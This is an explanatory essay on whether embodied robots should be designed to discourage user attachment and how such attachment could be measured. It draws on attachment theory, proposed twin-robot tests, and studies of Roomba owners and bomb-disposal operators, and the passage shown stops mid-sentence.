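# Should embodied robots be designed to discourage user attachment, and how would that be tested?

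## What is attachment to a robot?

In everyday use, attachment to a robot means a person's lasting emotional tie to a machine with a body. Researchers have described such ties to robot vacuum cleaners, bomb-disposal robots, furry robotic seals and talking tabletop companions.

Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, live with one such machine. After their second service dog died, Brenda Marquis wrote to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs. The couple received a wheeled robot with a googly-eyed screen for a face, which some people have likened to a coat rack. Its official name is Stretch 4, but they call it Robbie. ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) that it rolls out several times a day to prompt Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink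 water.

Giving a robot a name is weak evidence of attachment, and the news story doesn't make clear how attached the couple are. If the university laboratory that runs the robot ended the project, would the couple accept another Stretch, or would they want Robbie back? And if they grieved, should the designers have tried to prevent it?

The design question is whether people who build robots for homes, care homes and work teams should make them so that users grow less attached, and how to test whether the design worked. An attachment-limiting behaviour is anything a robot does, or refrains from doing, to keep attachment or dependence below some level. For example, a robot might never claim to have missed its user, or it might suggest calling a friend after a long evening of talk. Some manufacturers want to encourage attachment instead. Colin Angle, the former head of the vacuum-cleaner maker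 iRobot, unveiled a furry robot called Familiar in May 2026 and spoke of "machines that can build and sustain human connection" (quoted in Banino, *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, 2026).

### The robots in question

An embodied robot is a machine with a physical body that senses and acts in the same space as its user. An embodied robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression is also a social robot. A companion chatbot is software without a body, and its user has a continuing personal relationship with it through text or voice.

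Some embodied robots are clearly tools. The Roomba cleans floors, and soldiers send the PackBot to deal with roadside bombs. Neither needs a personality to do its job. Robotic pets include Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, and Sony's robotic dog AIBO. Familiar, still a prototype, also fits this group, although its makers say it is more than a pet. Talking companions such as ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop machine for older people, offer conversation but cannot fetch a glass of water. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that some US states now subsidise robot companions through public health-care programmes. Robbie is hard to place in any one of these groups because it does a carer's chores but also has a face.

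Humanoids are the newest household robots. In 2026, 1X is selling its NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription (Mielnik, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра noted in October that a human operator in a virtual-reality headset still controls it (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). An owner who grows fond of a NEO this year may therefore be responding partly to the remote operator's movements. A competitor, Tuesday Labs, is taking $200 deposits on a two-legged robot called Voxel, with deliveries no earlier than 2028. A former Pixar animator advises the company on Voxel's personality, according to the robotics news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

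### Where the idea comes from

The word "attachment" came to robotics from the study of infants. The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby thought his colleagues paid too much attention to children's fantasies and too little to what had happened to them. His first systematic research compared 44 juvenile thieves with a matched control group and linked the thieves' behavior to prolonged separation from the mother, as he and the developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth recalled in *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development* (1991). A child's tie to its mother was then usually called "dependency", and Bowlby chose "attachment" to avoid that word's theoretical associations. Ainsworth (1969) explained in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* that a dependent child wants help, attention or approval and cares little who gives it, whereas an attached child wants a particular person.

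*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) describes attachment in Bowlby's theory as a controller, much like a thermostat. The infant keeps track of how available a protective figure is. When danger or separation pushes the infant's sense of this availability below a set point, the infant cries, reaches or follows until it feels safe again. Fatigue, illness, pain, hunger and strange surroundings can also trigger this response. Once the infant feels safe, it goes back to exploring.

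The protective figure serves as a safe haven, comforting the child in distress, and as a secure base, supporting the child's exploration. Attachment in the strict sense is a lasting tie to one particular partner who serves both functions.

In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), Ainsworth extended attachment theory to adults. She defined an affectional bond as a fairly long-lasting tie to a partner who matters "as a unique individual" and whom nobody else could replace. An attachment is an affectional bond in which the person also looks to the partner for security. From her account, Khan and Blagrove drew five criteria for a bond and a sixth for attachment. The table lists them and adds what each might look like in the owner of a robotic dog.

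| Mark | What it means | A possible sign with a robotic dog |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The tie outlasts a passing interest | The owner still seeks the dog out after months, when its tricks no longer surprise |
| A specific partner | No equivalent can fully take the partner's place | The owner turns down an identical new dog and waits for the repair |
| Emotional significance | The partner matters to the person | The owner counts the dog as one of the household |
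| Wish for closeness | The person wants contact and enjoys reunion | The owner moves the charger next to the bed |
| Distress at separation | Unwanted separation hurts, and permanent loss brings grief | The owner mourns when the manufacturer stops making parts |
| Security | The person turns to the partner for comfort and ventures out more confidently because of it | After bad news the owner goes to the dog first, and then feels able to face other people |

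The second mark, selectivity, is a preference for a particular robot over an equivalent one. The fifth, separation distress, is upset at losing access to the robot against one's will. This distress is a reason for designers to consider continuity, which means keeping the robot, its memory and its character available, or ending the service in an orderly way.

Ainsworth counted a person as attached if they seek a closeness that would make them feel safe if they found it. She did not require the partner to provide that security, because some children have insecure attachments. She also placed the bond in the individual and not in the pair, so under her definition a person can form a bond with a machine that feels nothing.

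A mother loves her infant, wants it near and would grieve its loss, but Ainsworth did not call her bond an attachment, because a mother does not normally rely on her child for her own security. The owner of a robotic seal that acts as though it wants stroking may be bonded to it as a carer is to a dependant. That bond would have all five of the general marks but not the sixth, reliance on the other for security. Rabb, Law and colleagues, in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), acknowledge that people often protect, teach or nurse robots, but set those ties aside to study robots that meet human needs. Designers would find them hard to set aside, because a rule against offering comfort would not stop a robot from appealing for care.

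### What attachment is not

Attachment is most easily confused with liking, but people can like a robot and still be able to leave it. In a 2013 study by Huang and colleagues, 16 students built LEGO robots over two months and came to feel strongly positive about them. Rabb and colleagues point out that the students reported no bad feelings at separation, only some sadness at having to take the robots apart.

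Trust in a robot is a judgement about its performance, and it can exist without attachment. A soldier may rely completely on a bomb-disposal robot and still not mind swapping it for another of the same model. Some studies conflate trust with attachment. Khan and Blagrove describe a widely cited paper with "building social bonds" in its title that measured the bond with one multiple-choice question about closeness. The people who rated the robot as a stranger or an acquaintance were mainly those whose robot had malfunctioned, so the answers may have reflected only its reliability.

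Habit is also different from attachment. Someone who takes a pill each morning when a robot prompts them, and would do the same for a kitchen timer, has a habit. If a person needs a device for other reasons, as with a phone, using it often is weak evidence that they want to be near it.

Emotional dependence is reliance on the robot for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or crowds out other people. It can grow out of attachment, and people often treat the two as the same thing. A widower who stops answering his daughter's calls because he would rather talk to the robot is dependent in this sense. If he talks to the robot at night but still visits his daughter on Sundays, he may be just as attached without being dependent. Ainsworth's 1969 review says that attachments do not necessarily imply immaturity or helplessness, since children form them while they are gaining the skills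 that make them independent. An attachment figure can also serve as a secure base from which a person ventures out. A design that reduces attachment will therefore not necessarily reduce dependence, and it could remove a support that was helping someone get out of the house.

Attachment to a robot and deception about it can occur separately. Deception concerns what the user believes. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine. The usual remedy is transparency, which means telling the user, in words or by design, that the robot is a machine without feelings or a human mind. Sherry Turkle, who studied children with robotic dolls, warned that such toys understand nothing and merely push our "Darwinian buttons". But people can also become attached without any illusions. In a study by Sung and colleagues, some Roomba owners described a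 broken machine as "dead, sick, or hospitalized", though probably few of them thought a vacuum cleaner could be ill. Conversely, a child may be convinced that a toy robot loves her and forget it within a week.

### The dispute over the word

Most robot research uses "attachment" loosely, and much of this looseness comes from a definition meant for everyday objects. In 2004, the design writer Donald Norman described attachment to such objects as the sum of a person's emotional episodes with them, which reasonably explains why someone keeps an old teapot. Rabb and colleagues found that robotics researchers adopted Norman's definition and then often interpreted their results as if they had used Bowlby's.

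For *Exploring Emotional Connections* (2025), Mitchell and Jeon searched 15 years of research and kept 30 studies. Because attachment has no settled definition, they also searched for bonds, rapport, friendship and companionship. Seventeen of the studies took place in laboratories, and by Khan and Blagrove's count, sixteen of the 30 lasted less than a day. One of those sixteen, by Weiss and colleagues in 2009, examined emotional attachment to the robot dog AIBO among 129 children and 18 adults in a shopping mall. An encounter that short cannot show that people's feelings for a robot last.

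Rabb and colleagues would keep the word "attachment" for robots but treat it as a matter of degree. Their spectrum uses four features, which are the safe haven, the secure base, proximity seeking and separation distress. At the strong end all four are strongly present, as between an infant and a parent. At the weak end only some are present, or all are faint. They place the Roomba towards the weak end and Paro closest to the strong end, though still short of a pet. They also distinguish the attachment a robot could support from the attachment its users show. They rated robots' potential as low, but those ratings are based on machines that predate current language models and soon ran out of new things to say. A robot that remembers last week's conversation and always has something new to say would score higher on several of the features, so the scale is still useful for current robots but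 the ratings are less so.

Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) define attachment more strictly in *Examining attachment to robots*. As Khan and Blagrove quote them, the word "should be reserved for relationships" that show all four of the features social psychologists look for. The same four researchers wrote both papers, and in both they hold that few known ties to robots come near showing all four features. The papers differ only on whether the other ties should be called attachment.

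In a study by Gross and colleagues, nine older people lived with a robot called Max for three days, and eight were sad to part from it. That is a weak attachment on the spectrum but no attachment under the strict rule, because sadness at parting is only one of the four features.

Khan and Blagrove reject the spectrum because a single scale assumes that the parts of a tie rise and fall together, and evidence from humans and other animals suggests that they do not. A bomb-disposal operator may refuse an identical replacement for a wrecked robot without ever having gone to it for comfort. A care-home resident may be calmer with a robot seal on her lap and not mind which seal it is. Neither person is simply more attached than the other. Khan and Blagrove propose separate names for such ties and offer a procedure for classifying them. Mitchell and Jeon reply that applying the strict criteria would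 leave out much of the range of human-robot relationships.

Even specialists hesitate over whether a bond with an unusual partner counts as attachment. Granqvist and colleagues have studied whether believers are attached to God, who has no body and does not audibly reply. Khan and Blagrove quote them as finding that the relationship meets the definition of attachment, but Rabb and colleagues quote them as advising the phrase "attachment-like relationships" instead.

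Khan and Blagrove have the stronger scientific case, and their point matters for design because a measure that weakens one part of a tie may leave the others unchanged. But the strict sense would exclude nearly all the existing evidence, including many of the cases that worry people. From here on, "attachment" means any lasting emotional tie to a robot, as it does in most of the studies, and "strict attachment" means a tie in which the robot also serves as a safe haven and secure base.

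## How can attachment to a robot be measured?

Researchers usually measure attachment to a robot by asking people about it. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a social robot called Misty told people to stand up and stay active during a five-minute break. To measure attachment, the study had people rate seven statements, such as "I felt emotionally connected to Misty", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ratings like these are quick to collect and easy to compare, but someone who gives a high rating might have felt just as connected to any other Misty robot, and the feeling might not have lasted more than a few days.

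### What questionnaires miss

All thirty studies in the review by Mitchell and Jeon used subjective measures, meaning rating scales, interviews or written answers. Nine also used objective measures, such as how often people touched the robot. Many of the scales came from research on other relationships: a friendship questionnaire, a love questionnaire from 1970, several scales for pet owners, a scale for attachment to consumer products and another for rapport between customers and employees. Eight studies used original or unvalidated questions. Four had people rate the robot's traits, such as how cuddly or sweet it was.

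Mitchell and Jeon say that such trait ratings "do not measure attachment directly". Khan and Blagrove quote the phrase as if it applied to every instrument in the review, which overstates the original claim. Their wider complaint is still fair, because Mitchell and Jeon also observe that current measures often ignore the safe haven, the secure base and separation distress. The problem persists. Two research groups have each published an "AI Attachment Scale", and Khan and Blagrove note that answers to the two scales do not group into the same underlying dimensions.

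In a study by Huang and colleagues, 16 students built LEGO robots, and their scores on an adapted pet-attachment scale did not correlate significantly with their affection for the robots. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected in such a small group, but the result still gives little reason to use the scale.

Mitchell and Jeon report that scores on these scales increased in 16 of 17 studies, either over time or after the experimenters changed something about the robot, but they warn that studies without positive results may not have been published. People may also give a robot they find more pleasant higher ratings on almost any question. Sixteen studies ended within a day, which is too short for any scale to detect lasting attachment.

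When people are asked afterwards whether a robot comforted them, their answers depend partly on memory. *Towards Operationalizing Social Bonding in Human-Robot Dyads*, a 2023 paper, argues that these later reflections don't capture how stress rises and falls. According to Khan and Blagrove, repeated questions may even strengthen the bond by prompting people to express a commitment they might not otherwise have formed. Self-reports are even harder to interpret with newer robots. If a robot remembers its owner's stories and greets her by name, she may call it a friend even if she wouldn't mind having it replaced.

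Some researchers have looked at behaviour instead. Takada and colleagues studied 259 owners of LOVOT, a small companion robot on wheels, for two months and compared their scores on a pet-bonding scale with the robots' activity logs. Mitchell and Jeon report that the two correlated, and that hugging looked especially promising as an objective sign of attachment. Hugs can be logged without interrupting the owner with questions, but the log can't show whether she would hug a different LOVOT just as often.

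### Four questions and six verdicts

In September 2026, Khan and Blagrove proposed a procedure for answering four questions about a particular person and a particular robot, using tests from research on infants, pets and other animals. A hypothetical example helps show what each question involves. Dana is a healthy woman of 45 who has lived for six months with a talking robot dog she calls Otto.

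**Is there a tie?** Researchers look for four signs that Dana has a tie to Otto. Her interest continues after the novelty wears off, which takes at least a few weeks in long-term studies. She seeks Otto out when she doesn't need it for anything. She says that Otto matters to her. She is also distressed when her contact with Otto is actually interrupted, and her prediction of how she would feel is not enough. Researchers can observe all of these signs except the third, which requires asking Dana how much Otto matters to her. If any sign is missing, they cannot conclude under this procedure that she has a bond or an attachment.

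**Is the tie selective?** To test this, researchers need to record what Dana does when she could choose a second robot over Otto, ideally a physically identical one. The number of hours she has spent with Otto isn't enough to show that she prefers it. An early study that followed infants as they formed attachments found that the person a baby singled out was not reliably the one who did most of the feeding and washing.

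**What does the robot regulate in Dana's body?** A partner regulates someone's body when its presence changes a measurable state, for instance by reducing a rise in stress hormones. Testing this requires, at a minimum, comparing Dana's measurements with and without the robot. The result is a profile of separate effects, which Khan and Blagrove refuse to combine into a single score.

**Does Otto serve as a safe haven and secure base?** Researchers must expose Dana to stress or to a hard, unfamiliar task, vary whether Otto is available, and see whether her behaviour changes. They must also test selectivity, because these functions belong to a particular partner.

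The answers lead to one of six verdicts. In the table, "not shown" covers both a failed test and a test that nobody ran.

| Verdict | Tie | Selective | Regulates the body | Safe haven and secure base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment (strict sense) | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Affective social bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Affiliative preference | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
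| Affectional tie | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Non-specific regulation | Not required | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| No relationship to classify | Not shown | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Khan and Blagrove insist that researchers should report "not tested" separately from "not met", but readers will probably take the label in the last row, "no relationship to classify", to mean that someone looked for a relationship and found none. It usually means the encounter was too short to tell.

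### Testing Dana and Otto

Biologists test whether a vole has bonded by placing it between its familiar partner and a stranger and timing how long it sits beside each. In a partner-preference test for robots, Dana would spend several sessions in a room with Otto and an identical robot dog, free to play with either, while researchers timed her contact with each. The dogs need to be identical because if the second were slower or looked newer, the researchers would learn only whether she prefers competence or novelty.

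The substitution probe separates the robot's body from its past. Engineers prepare four versions:

- Otto with its memories of Dana
- Otto with those memories erased
- the twin with Otto's memories copied in
- the twin with no memories of her

Researchers can copy a robot's memories into a twin, which biologists cannot do with an animal. If a user, Dana, prefers her original robot, Otto, to a twin with all the same memories, Khan and Blagrove would count her attachment as selective. If she prefers whichever robot has the memories, they would attribute her preference to a "character" that a company can reproduce in another machine.

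That reading is open to doubt. If the twin is a perfect copy, Dana can identify Otto only if somebody tells her which dog is which, and then the researchers are measuring how much she cares about origins. If she follows the memories, she is hardly indifferent to her partner, since a factory reset would erase what she values even though a body swap would not. The probe is more useful for finding out what Dana is attached to, because a manufacturer could then judge whether a backup would spare her a loss. This matters more for robots that run on language models, because a company may be able to change such a robot's character by remote update without changing its body.

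Researchers can look for physiological signs of attachment using the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of a panel. They would measure the stress hormone cortisol in saliva samples taken before and after the test, or record heart-rate variability and skin conductance if the laboratory can't measure cortisol. Dana would take the test alone, with Otto and with the twin, on different days. If she recovers faster with Otto than with the twin, the effect is specific to Otto. If both dogs help equally, she finds robot dogs soothing, but that isn't evidence of a bond.

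Many physiological studies do not test whether people respond to one robot in particular. In *Inducing Calmness With Pocket-Sized Robotics* (2026), 18 children had heart rates 3.37 beats per minute lower on average when a handheld robot interacted with them than when it did not. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.32 beats, and the study had no second robot to show whether the response was specific to the first. Imamura and colleagues (2023) came closer by comparing owners of companion robots with non-owners. Khan and Blagrove report that contact with a robot lowered cortisol in both groups. This suggests that the calming did not depend on a history with the robot, although the study lacked the statistical test needed to show that the two groups responded equally.

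Khan and Blagrove are not quite consistent about this comparison. They define a bond by regulation that depends on a particular partner, but in their model report for other researchers, they conclude that there is an "affective social bond" after a stress test without a second robot. Dana could prefer Otto's company and still calm down just as well beside its twin, so a study that claims a bond should include the twin in the stress test too.

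Some effects of attachment might appear only when the user is at rest. On the theory that Khan and Blagrove adopt, the body comes to depend on a regular partner, so Dana's sleep or resting heart rate might adjust to Otto's presence. She could truthfully report that she enjoys the robot without knowing that she sleeps worse when it is away, and usage logs would not show this either. To detect it, researchers would need to measure her sleep and heart rate before Otto arrived and after it left. The theory comes from work on humans and other animals, and no robot study has demonstrated such a dependency.

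The "still-face" test comes from research on infants. A parent briefly stops responding while remaining in view, then carries on as before. Otto could freeze in mid-conversation for under a minute while a camera records Dana's reaction. A frozen robot also looks broken, though, so Dana might frown only because she is annoyed at a fault. Freezing the twin as well would help, because that annoyance should be about the same for both machines. Khan and Blagrove advise against staging separations between robots and children, care-home residents or other vulnerable users, and would study naturally occurring outages instead.

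Researchers can use a puzzle to test whether Otto is a secure base for Dana. The design follows a 2013 experiment by Horn, Huber and Range, who gave dogs a difficult manipulation task with and without their owners. Dana would work on an insoluble problem in four conditions: without Otto, with Otto silent, with Otto encouraging her, and with the silent twin. The researchers would time how long she persists and how soon she returns to the puzzle after a failure, and count her glances at the robot. If Otto is a secure base, she should persist longer with it, even when it is silent, and the twin should have no effect.

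Khan and Blagrove consider this the easiest of their tests to start with, because the session needs little more than a fixed camera and ordinary software. But the researchers must still obtain the twin and wait for Dana and Otto to build up a history.

### What published studies have established

Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure to a selection of published studies, and none received the verdict "attachment" or "affective social bond". They conclude that no human-robot pair in the literature has met both criteria for a bond, selectivity and regulation. None of the studies with the best evidence about the body also had the best evidence about the relationship.

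Seven studies had no relationship to classify, though most used the word "bond" or "bonding". In one by Salek Shahrezaie and colleagues (2021), 16 people listened to two robot speeches of under three minutes each and rated a single statement about feeling a bond with the robot while it spoke. Spatola and Chaminade (2022) had a more useful design. They scanned people's brains during twelve one-minute conversations with a human and twelve with a robot. The experiment could have tested selectivity if it had used a second robot instead of the human.

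Other studies have established only that a tie exists. Scimex's *When retired robots become part of the family* reported that 18 of 19 families still had Luka, an owl-like robot that helps children learn to read, four years after researchers handed them out. This is good evidence that the tie persisted, but nobody had taken the robots away, so the families' distress at separation remains untested. Some parents also said they kept Luka more for their own nostalgia than for their children, so it is unclear whose tie had lasted.

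The evidence for selectivity comes mainly from owners of Sony's AIBO who paid an outside firm to keep their own robotic dogs running when they could have had a working replacement. Their payments are more persuasive evidence of a preference than a rating would be. But the comparison was uncontrolled, and a newer model differs from an old one in more than its history with the owner.

Two studies of robotic seals reported results for groups, so neither could show whether any resident depended on a particular seal. Wada and Shibata (2007) found improved stress-hormone profiles in the urine of care-house residents during their first month with two shared seals, but without a control condition they could not separate the seals' effect from the effect of novelty. Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial that compared a working seal with a switched-off one and with usual care. They recorded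 mood, agitation and engagement, but no such bodily measure.

Nozawa and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a safe haven. As Khan and Blagrove describe the study, families had a robot at home for seven days. The researchers recorded heart activity and the time children spent touching the robot while mother and child separated and reunited. The children touched the robot significantly more during the separation. A safe-haven test is meant to detect this seeking out of the robot under stress, which goes beyond growing calmer in its presence.

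Even so, the verdict was only "non-specific regulation". The study compared children who had a robot with children who did not, but it did not offer any child a second robot. A child whose mother has just left might cling to any robot, or to a soft toy, and a week is too short for the novelty of a new robot to wear off. Khan and Blagrove suggest observing the same child with the robot, without it, and with a matched robot. That would be a better experiment, but it would require withholding the robot while the mother is away, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice about children.

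The grading involved some discretion. Khan and Blagrove chose the studies as a cross-section and did not hold them to the full standard. They judged that the Luka families had formed a tie, although nobody had observed a separation. They found no relationship to classify in a five-month classroom study of toddlers by Tanaka and colleagues (2007), which also lacked evidence about separation, as well as evidence that the robot mattered to the children. Other graders might move a study or two between the lower verdicts, but they would struggle to move one into the top two, because no experiment has yet compared a person's own robot with an identical one while the person is under stress.

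### Do strict criteria leave out too much?

Mitchell and Jeon object that weak attachment matters too. They argue that a household robot may need only weak attachment to do its job, and that even weak attachment can affect how satisfied people are and how much they use the robot.

The six verdicts address much of this objection, since a fond Roomba owner can have an affectional tie, and someone who would be soothed by any robotic seal still gets a verdict. The two sides also want similar experiments. Mitchell and Jeon propose adapting the Strange Situation, Ainsworth's laboratory procedure in which a parent leaves an infant in an unfamiliar room and then returns. Their version would include an exploration task, a stressful episode and temporary removal of the robot. It lacks the identical second robot, the part of Khan and Blagrove's procedure most worth adding.

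A designer would still find the verdicts too coarse, because they can miss changes of degree. Suppose a manufacturer stops Otto from claiming to miss its owner, and Dana's preference for Otto over the twin falls from forty extra minutes a day to ten. Her verdict stays the same, although the change may be just what the manufacturer wanted. Reporting the minutes, the cortisol and the time spent on the puzzle separately, alongside the verdict, would let a designer track each one without treating them as a single quantity called attachment.

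None of the four questions detects emotional dependence. A man who has stopped seeing his friends because he has a talking robot, but who would accept any other talking robot in its place, would fail the selectivity test, so the procedure would not classify him as attached. Khan and Blagrove acknowledge that their procedure does not show whether a bond helps or harms the person. To find out, researchers would also have to record changes in the rest of the person's life, starting with how much time they spend with other people.

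## Do people become attached to robots built only as tools?

Some people grow fond of robots that have no face, can't hold a conversation, and are built only to clean floors or disarm bombs. The main evidence comes from a 2007 study of robot vacuum owners and from interviews with US bomb-disposal personnel published in 2013. People in both groups named their robots and looked after them, and some felt a loss when a robot was gone. It is much less clear whether such feelings change what people do at work.

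### Robot vacuum cleaners

*My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) found that owners who developed what the paper calls intimacy with a Roomba took more pleasure in cleaning. Two-thirds of the study's 30 committed users had named the machine and half had given it a gender, according to Popular Science's *Emotional Attachment To Roombas Suggests Humans Can Love Their ‘Bots* (2010). Others rearranged their homes for it, tidied up before it started or bought rugs that wouldn't tangle its wheels.

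These proportions can't be applied to owners in general, because the researchers searched the internet for "Roomba-attached individuals", as LAist reported. Some of the behaviour also has a practical explanation, since anyone who wants a clean floor has a reason to buy a rug that the robot can cross.

Names and costumes are harder to explain that way. LAist also described a small family business that sold animal costumes for Roombas, perhaps five a day that season. One of the sellers said the idea came from a sibling who watched the robot move around the floor and thought it looked like an animal. The Roomba had no face, but its movement was enough to suggest a living thing. A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) calls a robot vacuum Helen, follows it around the house and lifts things out of its way, while noting that Helen has no nose or sense of smell.

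### Bomb-disposal robots

For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 current and former members of US military bomb-disposal teams. All but one were men, and 15 came from the Army. They were aged 22 to 49 and had served for 13 years on average. Their robots, such as the TALON and the PackBot, were remote-controlled tracked machines with cameras and a gripping arm. An operator drives the robot up to a suspected bomb while staying at a safe distance.

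Carpenter interviewed nine of them in coffee shops and the other fourteen over Skype. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes and followed a short questionnaire. Her twelve prepared questions covered their training, a typical day in the field and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She and a colleague coded the transcripts separately, and two serving bomb-disposal technicians checked the findings.

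Everyone defined a robot as some kind of tool, device or machine. Several dismissed the idea of being attached to one. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration", because it would lose radio contact or start spinning in circles for no obvious reason. (Carpenter changed the names of the people and also of the robots, since a robot's real name could have given its operator away.)

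Other interviewees called robots tools but then talked about them quite differently. Brady's team named its TALON Elly, and he would coax it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Wade called his robot Fido and kept it as clean and well charged as he could, partly because he would have to approach the bomb himself if the robot failed. Connor's team slept in its truck with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". After an explosion destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots. Connor told this story as a joke about keeping up morale, and it suggests that another robot could take Danielle's place.

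Losing a robot brought mixed feelings. Jed, a Navy team leader, said he felt angry that somebody had blown up his robot, a little melancholy, and relieved that it was the robot "and not us". He ended with "Poor little fella." Ben recalled that after a bomb destroyed a friend's robot, a sign appeared outside with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" Ben said he felt a sense of loss when a robot was destroyed, but nothing close to what he would feel if a friend were wounded.

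Carpenter found that people spoke of attachment in three ways. Some described the robot as a mascot or animal, some as a humanlike companion, and others as an extension of themselves. David called it "an extension of my hands", and Simon said he could recognise an operator's attitude from the way a robot worked. This last kind of tie fits poorly with Bowlby's theory, in which people turn to an attachment figure for protection. It also fits poorly with questionnaires borrowed from research on pets and friends, because an operator could be badly upset by the loss of a robot he never thought of as a companion.

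Soldiers name rifles and tanks too, but Carpenter noticed that her interviewees used this human language for their robots and not for their other everyday tools. Jed said a robot is "not a hammer, it's not a wrench", because he could see it moving, apparently on its own, and doing things he didn't want to do himself. He also said that one of his younger teams had named some of its robots, while the idea never came up with an older team. So the people and their circumstances seem to matter as well as the machine.

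### Do operators refuse a replacement?

The best-known story of loyalty to one particular robot comes from Colin Angle, then chief executive of its manufacturer, iRobot. He told a technology conference that soldiers had grieved for a robot called Scooby Doo, which blew up after 35 successful missions. One of them told the repair technicians, "Please fix Scooby Doo because he saved my life." Rothstein reported the remark for Reuters in *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots*. The remark is second-hand, and the soldier only asks for a repair, so it doesn't show that he would have refused an identical replacement.

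An operator may also have practical reasons for wanting his own robot back. Brady didn't think he would miss a specific robot, because his team had spares. But each one had looser or tighter controls and other quirks, so if he switched after four months with one, he would "have to learn a whole new robot". Because robots of the same model can handle differently, an operator's preference for the familiar one is weak evidence of selectivity.

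Army repair shops could provide better evidence than either anecdote. According to the U.S. Army's *Robot repair shop helps keep troops safe*, technicians swapped a damaged robot for another if they couldn't repair it within four hours. The U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* also notes that operators did not always get the same machine back. Counting how many operators objected, and checking whether they objected less when the replacement's controls felt the same, would show how common attachment to a particular robot was.

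### Does attachment change decisions under risk?

Carpenter's interviewees said that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Rashad, an Army sergeant, said his team used robots "because they're expendable". When Carpenter asked Brady whether he had ever hesitated to send a robot for fear of losing it, he answered "yes and no", then said that losing a robot was much better than losing a person. His "yes" seems to have been about the trouble of learning a new robot. A master sergeant similarly told AFCEA, a military communications association, that a team may send a robot to blow itself up along with the bomb.

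Press coverage gave a different account. The University of Washington announced the research in Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, although the article reports that the soldiers denied any such effect. Carpenter herself worried about it, telling Armstrong, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making", a claim that goes well beyond her data. Harper's then wrote that soldiers "were growing too attached". The introduction to Holland Michel's *The Professor of Robot Love*, a 2013 interview with Carpenter, said they were falling in love with their robots, while Carpenter called their reactions "very normal".

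The mistake also appears in a research paper, *Subgroup Formation in Human–Robot Teams* (You and Robert, 2019), which cites Carpenter's dissertation as evidence that attachment made operators hesitant to use their robots and made their teams less effective. Carpenter's interviewees denied hesitating, and she did not measure any team's effectiveness.

The technicians' denials don't settle the question either, because protecting a robot would be a serious professional failing to admit. Several interviewees also said that they put their feelings aside during a mission. Marcus, of the Air Force, tended to feel the stress only afterwards. Someone like him might well not notice a few seconds' reluctance to send a robot into danger.

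The choice people discussed was also too easy to reveal much about attachment. None of the twelve prepared questions asked about decisions under risk, so Carpenter raised the subject in follow-ups, and people answered by comparing a robot with a human life. Almost anyone would give up the robot. Attachment is more likely to show in closer decisions, such as which of two robots to send. Jeremy, an Army team leader, mentioned that when a robot gets stuck or loses its connection, somebody may have to walk out and fetch it. Attachment would put a person in danger if it led an operator to do that sooner, or when he could have left the robot behind.

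Carpenter could not watch missions because access to military work is restricted. Mission records could show how long a team waited before sending a robot, which robot it chose, and how often someone went to retrieve it. Researchers could then compare operators who had used the same robot for months with operators who had just received a replacement. The comparison would be imperfect because a new robot is also harder to drive, and the teams that lose robots may have the most dangerous work.

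Researchers could test for attachment more cleanly on a training range. Operators could practise until they drove two identical robots equally well, but use only one in team exercises for several months. The researchers would then set a task likely to destroy a robot and assign one of the two at random. If operators delayed longer before sending the familiar robot, or took more personal risk to spare it, a difference in driving skill could not explain their behaviour.

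### Attachment and teamwork

Laboratory experiments have measured performance directly, though with much tamer robots. In *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2018), 114 people with an average age of 23 worked in teams of two. Each person drove a small LEGO robot by remote control. Each team's first robot carried five water bottles around obstacles to a halfway point, and the second took them to the finish. The three fastest of the 57 teams won cash prizes.

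You and Robert randomly assigned teams to four conditions. In one, each person first built the head of their own robot, which took about eight and a half minutes. In another, the team chose a name, put on basketball jerseys, and dressed its robots in baby clothes with the university's name on them. Teams in the third condition did both, and teams in the fourth did neither. After the task, participants rated seven statements, such as "This robot is dear to me", from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings in each team.

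Both treatments raised attachment, but the average rating was only 2.82, slightly below the middle of the scale. More attached teams finished faster (r = −0.32). A team one standard deviation above the average in attachment took about 16 seconds less on a task that averaged 4 minutes 19 seconds. Members of more attached teams were also more eager to keep working together.

You and Robert's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that attachment improves performance. Participants saw their time before they rated their robots, so doing well may have made them fonder of the robots. The names and jerseys were associated with both higher attachment and faster times, perhaps because they made the two people on each team cooperate better. Holding that treatment constant shrinks the correlation between attachment and time to about −0.21, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 57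 teams.

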